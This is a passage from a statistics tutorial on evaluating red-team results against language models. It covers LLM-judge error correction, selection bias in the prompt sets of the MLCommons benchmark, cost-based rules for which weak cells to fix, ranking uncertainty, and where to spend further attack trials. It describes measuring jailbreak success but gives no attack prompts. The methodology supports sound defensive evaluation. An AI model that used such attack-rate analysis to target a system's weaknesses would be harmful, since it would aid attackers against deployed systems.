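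This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. Arawjo's evalstats software uses a refined version that relies less on the judge when its verdicts predict the human labels poorly. Because people label a random sample, the correction is valid for the category's average even if the judge's errors differ between the category's cells. It would not be valid if people labelled only the responses that were flagged or looked interesting.

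The gain depends on r, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With N responses and L human labels, the corrected estimate is about as precise as

L / (1 − r²(1 − L/N))

human labels alone. If r² is 0.4, the 40 labels in the example are worth about 61. In a cell with 24 responses, 15 labels are worth only about 18, so the team might as well label the other nine. The method is therefore useful for whole categories and attack types, but of little help in the smallest cells. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition, and the software's minimum of 15 items applies to human labels too. The team must also keep the labelled sample separate from any responses it used to improve the judge.

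A judge's verdicts can need correction even when they agree closely with people's. In one of Arawjo's simulations, agreement on pass-or-fail results was 0.81 on a standard measure that corrects for chance, a level conventionally called "almost perfect". Yet about 37% of tests on the uncorrected verdicts found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%. A small but consistent bias against one group of responses can produce a statistically significant difference if there are enough responses.

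### Prompts and settings chosen because they worked

Even with independent trials and a perfect judge, a table can mislead if the team chose its prompts or attack settings because they had worked before. Many teams keep a collection of past successes and rerun it on each new version of a system. Success rates on that collection reflect unusually effective prompts. If the phishing prompts came from past successes and the privacy prompts from a general list, the system will look more vulnerable to phishing than to privacy attacks, even if it isn't.

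Partial pooling can't correct for this selection, because the model has no data on prompts that the team tried and discarded. If the selection inflated the success rate in every cell, it also inflated the group average, and shrinkage will move the estimates for small cells towards a rate that is too high.

Maple and colleagues used earlier results to select both the attack settings and the prompts for the MLCommons benchmark. For each attack, they tried various settings on about 15 development prompts and three models, and kept the settings with the highest success rates. They didn't reuse those prompts in the benchmark, so the final rates are fair estimates for attacks tuned in this way. But one of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B, was later one of the eight systems tested, and had also helped generate the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate how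 much that system weakens under attack.

The effect of the prompt selection is harder to predict. A candidate prompt passed screening if the benchmark's own judge marked at least two of the twelve screening systems' responses as unsafe. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of safe responses to plain requests, a prompt that no system ever answers unsafely has a 34% chance of passing. The next step favoured prompts that most systems had handled safely, so it may have kept many that passed only because of judge errors. The two human reviewers could have removed some of these, but they were choosing prompts that had a clear harmful aim and were easy to transform, not checking the judge's verdicts.

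The same step removed many prompts that most systems had answered unsafely, so the selection could have made the systems look safer or less safe than they would on a random sample. If MLCommons kept the results for all of the roughly 12,000 candidate prompts, it could estimate how far the chosen seeds differ from the rest. Reweighting the benchmark's results would correct only part of the difference, because reweighting can't show how the attacks would have worked on kinds of prompts that the screening excluded entirely.

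## Which mistakes cost more and where to spend further trials

A developer choosing which of the eight cells to fix may work on one whose attack success rate was acceptable (a false alarm) or leave alone one whose rate was too high (a missed weakness). The four views differ partly because they give these mistakes different weight. Table-wide error control limits false alarms but leads to more missed weaknesses. People who treat one successful attack as reason enough to act worry mostly about missed weaknesses. Partial pooling minimises squared error, which makes an estimate 10 points too high exactly as bad as one 10 points too low. None of these weightings suits every harm, so it helps to state how bad each mistake would be.

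### A rule for when to act

Let c_false be the cost of a false alarm, including engineers' time and any harmless requests that the system refuses after an unnecessary fix. Let c_miss be the cost of a missed weakness. If q is the probability that a cell's true rate exceeds a tolerable level, the expected costs are

acting: (1 − q) × c_false

not acting: q × c_miss

Acting is cheaper when

q > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

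The rule applies the general principle of choosing the action with the best expected outcome, which *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) credits to the statistician Dennis Lindley. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when q is above 50%. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%. A developer who waits until q reaches 95% in effect treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss, which would be hard to defend for weapons requests.

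Suppose the tolerable level is 30%. The probability of exceeding it depends heavily on how much the analyst pools:

| Cell | Successes / trials | Own trials only (uniform prior) | Prior weight 10 | Prior weight 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 6 / 20 | 55% | 30% | 10% |
| G | 3 / 5 | 93% | 55% | 16% |
| H | 0 / 4 | 17% | 5% | 2% |

With the prior weight of 37 trials estimated earlier, the developer should leave all three cells alone if a miss is as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is twenty times as bad, the developer should act on E and G, even though their pooled estimates of 23% and 24% are below the tolerable level. H would justify action only if a miss were about 44 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio could be reasonable if H covers a catastrophic harm.

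An analyst who refuses to pool would act on E and G even if both kinds of mistake were equally bad, and on all three cells if misses were twenty times as bad. At that higher ratio, analysts who pool and those who don't would both act on E and G, but they could still disagree about H. With a prior weight of 10, H's probability is almost exactly at the threshold, so a report should state that the decision about H depends on the model.

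The rule treats a true rate of 31% as no better than one of 90%. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of successful attacks, the expected harm from a cell is

severity × expected number of attempts × pooled estimate

With equal numbers of attempts, H would be fixed before G if a success in H did at least 1.4 times as much harm as one in G. Severity can easily differ by more than that between harm categories, so it may affect the order of fixes more than the difference between the two estimates does.

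### How uncertain a ranking is

In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) used simulation to measure the uncertainty in rankings of institutions such as schools and hospitals. They drew a plausible value for each institution, ranked the values, repeated this thousands of times and reported the range that held 95% of each institution's ranks.

For 17 heart surgeons in New York, separate estimates of patient mortality placed only five confidently in the upper or lower half of the ranking. A multilevel model, which pools data across surgeons, placed only two. Pooling makes each surgeon's estimate more accurate but moves the estimates closer together, so their order becomes less certain. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommend using rankings to choose candidates for further study, not to pass judgement. Marshall and Spiegelhalter likewise warn in *Reliability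 of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* that comparisons may unfairly penalise or reward clinics with few cases.

The same kind of calculation for the eight cells, with the prior weight fixed at 37, gives roughly these probabilities:

| Cell | Trials | Pooled estimate | Chance of being the worst | Chance of being among the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | 24% | 35% | 55% |
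| E | 20 | 23% | 28% | 50% |
| C | 40 | 21% | 15% | 34% |
| A | 120 | 20% | 7% | 22% |
| H | 4 | 17% | 7% | 16% |
| D | 24 | 16% | 4% | 11% |
| B | 80 | 16% | 2% | 6% |
| F | 12 | 14% | 2% | 6% |

G has the highest estimate but is probably not the worst cell. H is about as likely as A to be the worst, despite its lower estimate, because four trials leave much more room for a high true rate.

Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed confidence sets for ranks that don't require a model of how the cells vary. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which compares every pair of cells, adjusts for the number of comparisons, and counts how many cells are significantly above and below each one. If two of eight cells are significantly above a cell and three are significantly below it, the confidence set for its rank is 3 to 5. A related confidence set contains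 every cell that could be among the worst k.

Their general method relies on large samples. They also describe an exact version for vote shares in a single poll, but red-team cells have separate trials. For small cells, an analyst could compare the pairs using Fisher's exact test with a Bonferroni correction. The smallest p-value among the 28 pairs in the constructed table is 0.015, for G against F, which is above the 0.0018 threshold for significance. Without a model, therefore, every cell's confidence set runs from rank 1 to rank 8, and the data don't rule out any ordering of the cells.

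### Why pooled estimates also mislead as rankings

Small cells crowd both ends of a list sorted by raw rate, but sorting by pooled estimate creates the opposite problem and over-represents large cells. Gelman and Price (1999) showed this in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*. They simulated kidney-cancer death rates in US counties, with true rates unrelated to population, and highlighted the top tenth by each measure. The average county had 80,000 people, while the highlighted counties averaged 16,000 when chosen by raw rate and 190,000 when chosen by pooled estimate.

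Pooling keeps small counties out of the top group by holding their estimates close to the average, and it does the same to cell G. With the prior weight held at 37, even five successes in five trials would give cell G an estimate of only 28%. A developer who fixes only cells with pooled estimates above 30% would never fix a five-trial cell, whatever its results.

Ranking cells by the probability that they exceed some level doesn't solve this, because that ranking also depends on how many trials each cell had. Gelman and Price suggest showing several complete sets of rates drawn from the posterior, each with its own top group marked. If the model is right, a cell's chance of being marked in a given draw, averaged over the results it might have had, doesn't depend on its number of trials. A sparse cell would be marked in some draws and not others, which shows the uncertainty. But they expect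 most audiences to find these displays confusing, and say they know of no satisfactory map for general use.

A red team should keep one list of cells to fix, chosen by the cost rule, and another of cells that need more trials. A sparse cell can belong on the second list even if its pooled estimate is unremarkable.

### Where to spend the next 50 trials

Equal allocation gives each of the eight cells six or seven more trials. It is simple and leaves no cell out, but A and B already have 200 trials between them, so a few more would improve their estimates very little.

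Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, aims for the most precise overall average. If cell i has weight W in that average, its contribution to the variance is W²p(1−p)/n. One more trial reduces this by about W²p(1−p)/n², and the budget does the most good when that reduction is the same in every cell. Solving for n gives

n ∝ W × √(p(1−p))

With equal weights and pooled estimates, the square roots range only from 0.35 to 0.42, so a red team starting a new test would divide its trials almost evenly among the cells. Because the red team has already run 305 trials, the next 50 should go to the cells furthest below their targets: 20 to G, 18 to H, 8 to F and 4 to E.

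Raw rates are unsafe in this formula because groups with no successes, such as F and H, would have square roots of zero and get no more trials. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets a minimum number of trials for each group. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds 0.75 to every square root. Because the square roots never exceed 0.5, no group then gets more than 1.7 times as many trials per question as another. This cautious method groups questions by how much a weaker model's answers vary, and it still reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling on ordinary benchmarks.

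Neyman allocation improves the estimate of the average, but the developer may care more about deciding which cells to fix. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* defines the expected value of sample information as the expected benefit of deciding after seeing new data instead of now, so a trial has value only if its result could change a decision.

Suppose again that a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for q is 4.8%. The developer would already act on G, and ten more trials would reverse that only if all ten failed, which has about a 9% chance. E is closer to the threshold, and there is about a 32% chance that ten trials would remove it from the list by producing at most one success. C and H are below the threshold, and either would be added if ten trials produced four or more successes. The chance of that is only 15% for C and 9% for H, but catching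 a weakness matters twenty times as much as avoiding a false alarm.

| Cell | Equal | Neyman, counting earlier trials | By value to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| D | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 7 | 4 | 30 |
| F | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| G | 7 | 20 | 0 |
| H | 6 | 18 | 10 |
| Expected saving, in false alarms | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The last column shows the best division of trials in blocks of ten, calculated with the prior weight of 37 and assuming independent trials. Several other divisions save almost as much, such as giving 20 trials each to E and H and 10 to C.

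Cell G has the highest observed rate but gets no further trials, because the developer has already decided to act on it and trials are more useful where the decision is still open. If the mistakes were equally serious, the developer would act on no cell. G would then be the best cell to test, because 20 more trials there would have about a 6% chance of changing the decision, compared with under 1% for E. A red team therefore needs to know how serious each mistake is before it can decide where to test.

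These calculations also depend on the pooling model, which could be wrong about an exceptional cell. Reserving a few trials for cells such as F would partly guard against this error.

### Adaptive allocation in recent tests

A red team can also revise its plan after every trial, and Thompson sampling is a common method for this. It draws one plausible failure rate for each cell from that cell's posterior, then tests the cell with the highest draw. Cells with high rates get many trials, but uncertain cells occasionally get a high draw and are tested too.

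In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) multiplied each draw by a severity score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. They replayed 824 recorded trials of an AI airline agent on 70 scenarios, none of which involved attacks. With a budget of 50 trials, their best method found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that an allocation chosen with perfect knowledge of the results would have found, compared with 25% for equal allocation. A much simpler rule, which usually tested the scenario with the highest product of severity and observed failure rate, found 82%. Most of the gain over equal allocation therefore came from using severity and earlier results, and the more elaborate statistics added only 4 percentage points.

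These figures overstate the benefit for a red team looking for new weaknesses. The measure counts every failure equally, so a tenth failure in the same scenario adds as much as the first. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied ones. They also warn against treating a scenario with few trials as verified safe, because the method has left it "unexamined".

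Two papers apply adaptive testing to attacks on language models. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that past success rates are a good starting point for choosing attacks, and that feedback from the current test corrects the order when the system or its defences have changed. *CART* (2026) cautions that the share of tests in each risk category reflects how the method allocated them, not how common the risk is in the real world. In one of its experiments, the category with the highest failure rate received relatively few tests.

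Within each cell, a red team usually learns more from trying new prompts than from repeating the same ones, but it needs some repetition to predict what a persistent attacker could achieve. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), a budget of about 8,000 attempts gave the most accurate predictions when spread over about 800 harmful requests with ten attempts each.

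### How adaptive testing biases raw rates

If results influence how many trials a cell gets, its raw rate is not correct on average. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. A tester tries two cells once each, then gives a third trial to whichever did better, or to cell 1 if they tie. Cell 2 gets the extra trial only if it succeeded and cell 1 failed. That trial tends to pull cell 2's lucky 100% down towards the true rate, but after a failure cell 2 stays at 0% because it gets no further trial. If both true rates are 18.7%, the raw rates average 17.3% for cell 1 and 12.5% for cell 2.

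Stopping after a success has the opposite effect. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, consider a tester who stops at the first success. If the true rate is p, the average observed rate is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

At a true rate of 18.7%, this is 39%, more than twice as high. Picking the highest cell afterwards adds the winner's curse. Shin and colleagues show that when a tester favours promising cells, stops on good results and then reports the best cell, the combined bias can go in either direction, so no simple correction to the raw rate will work.

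The pooled Bayesian estimate needs no correction if the tester decided when to stop by looking at the results, provided the model includes every trial and its prior is reasonable. The stopping rule doesn't change the term p^k(1−p)^(n−k) behind the estimate, where p is the attack success rate and k is the number of successes in n trials. Ordinary confidence intervals and p-values do depend on the stopping rule.

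Corrections exist, but evidence about how well they estimate rates is limited. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies from health research. Only 8 of the 35 studies for which bias was relevant measured it, and only 5 of 12 checked how often their intervals contained the true value.

A fresh confirmation sample, like the earlier retests of shortlisted cells, is simpler. Nie and colleagues note that an analyst who can collect new data without adapting to the results gets unbiased estimates. The red team fixes the number of trials in advance, draws new prompts, runs every trial regardless of the results so far, and reports the new rate separately from the earlier one.

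### What to report for one cell

This template covers what a reader needs to interpret a cell. It uses G as the example, with invented details about the prompts and the judge.

| Item | Entry for cell G |
|---|---|
| Successes / trials | 3 / 5, one attempt per trial |
| Raw rate | 60% (95% Wilson interval 23–88%) |
| Pooled estimate | 24% (95% interval 12–37%, or about 12–46% allowing for uncertainty about how much cells differ) |
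| Pooled with | The other seven cells, prior weight 37 trials |
| Distinct prompts | 5, none of them versions of the same request |
| Judge error | A person checked all five verdicts and changed none |
| Chosen after seeing the data? | Yes, for the highest raw rate of eight cells |
| Fresh confirmation trials | None yet |
| Decision | Act: 16% chance of exceeding 30%, above the 4.8% threshold for a miss twenty times as costly as a false alarm |

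For a larger cell, the judge entry should give the false-positive and false-negative rates, the number of human labels used to estimate them, and whether those labels came from the same system and attack as the cell. The number of distinct prompts should also account for shared sources. In one of Qiu's tests, 40 programming tasks from two software projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.
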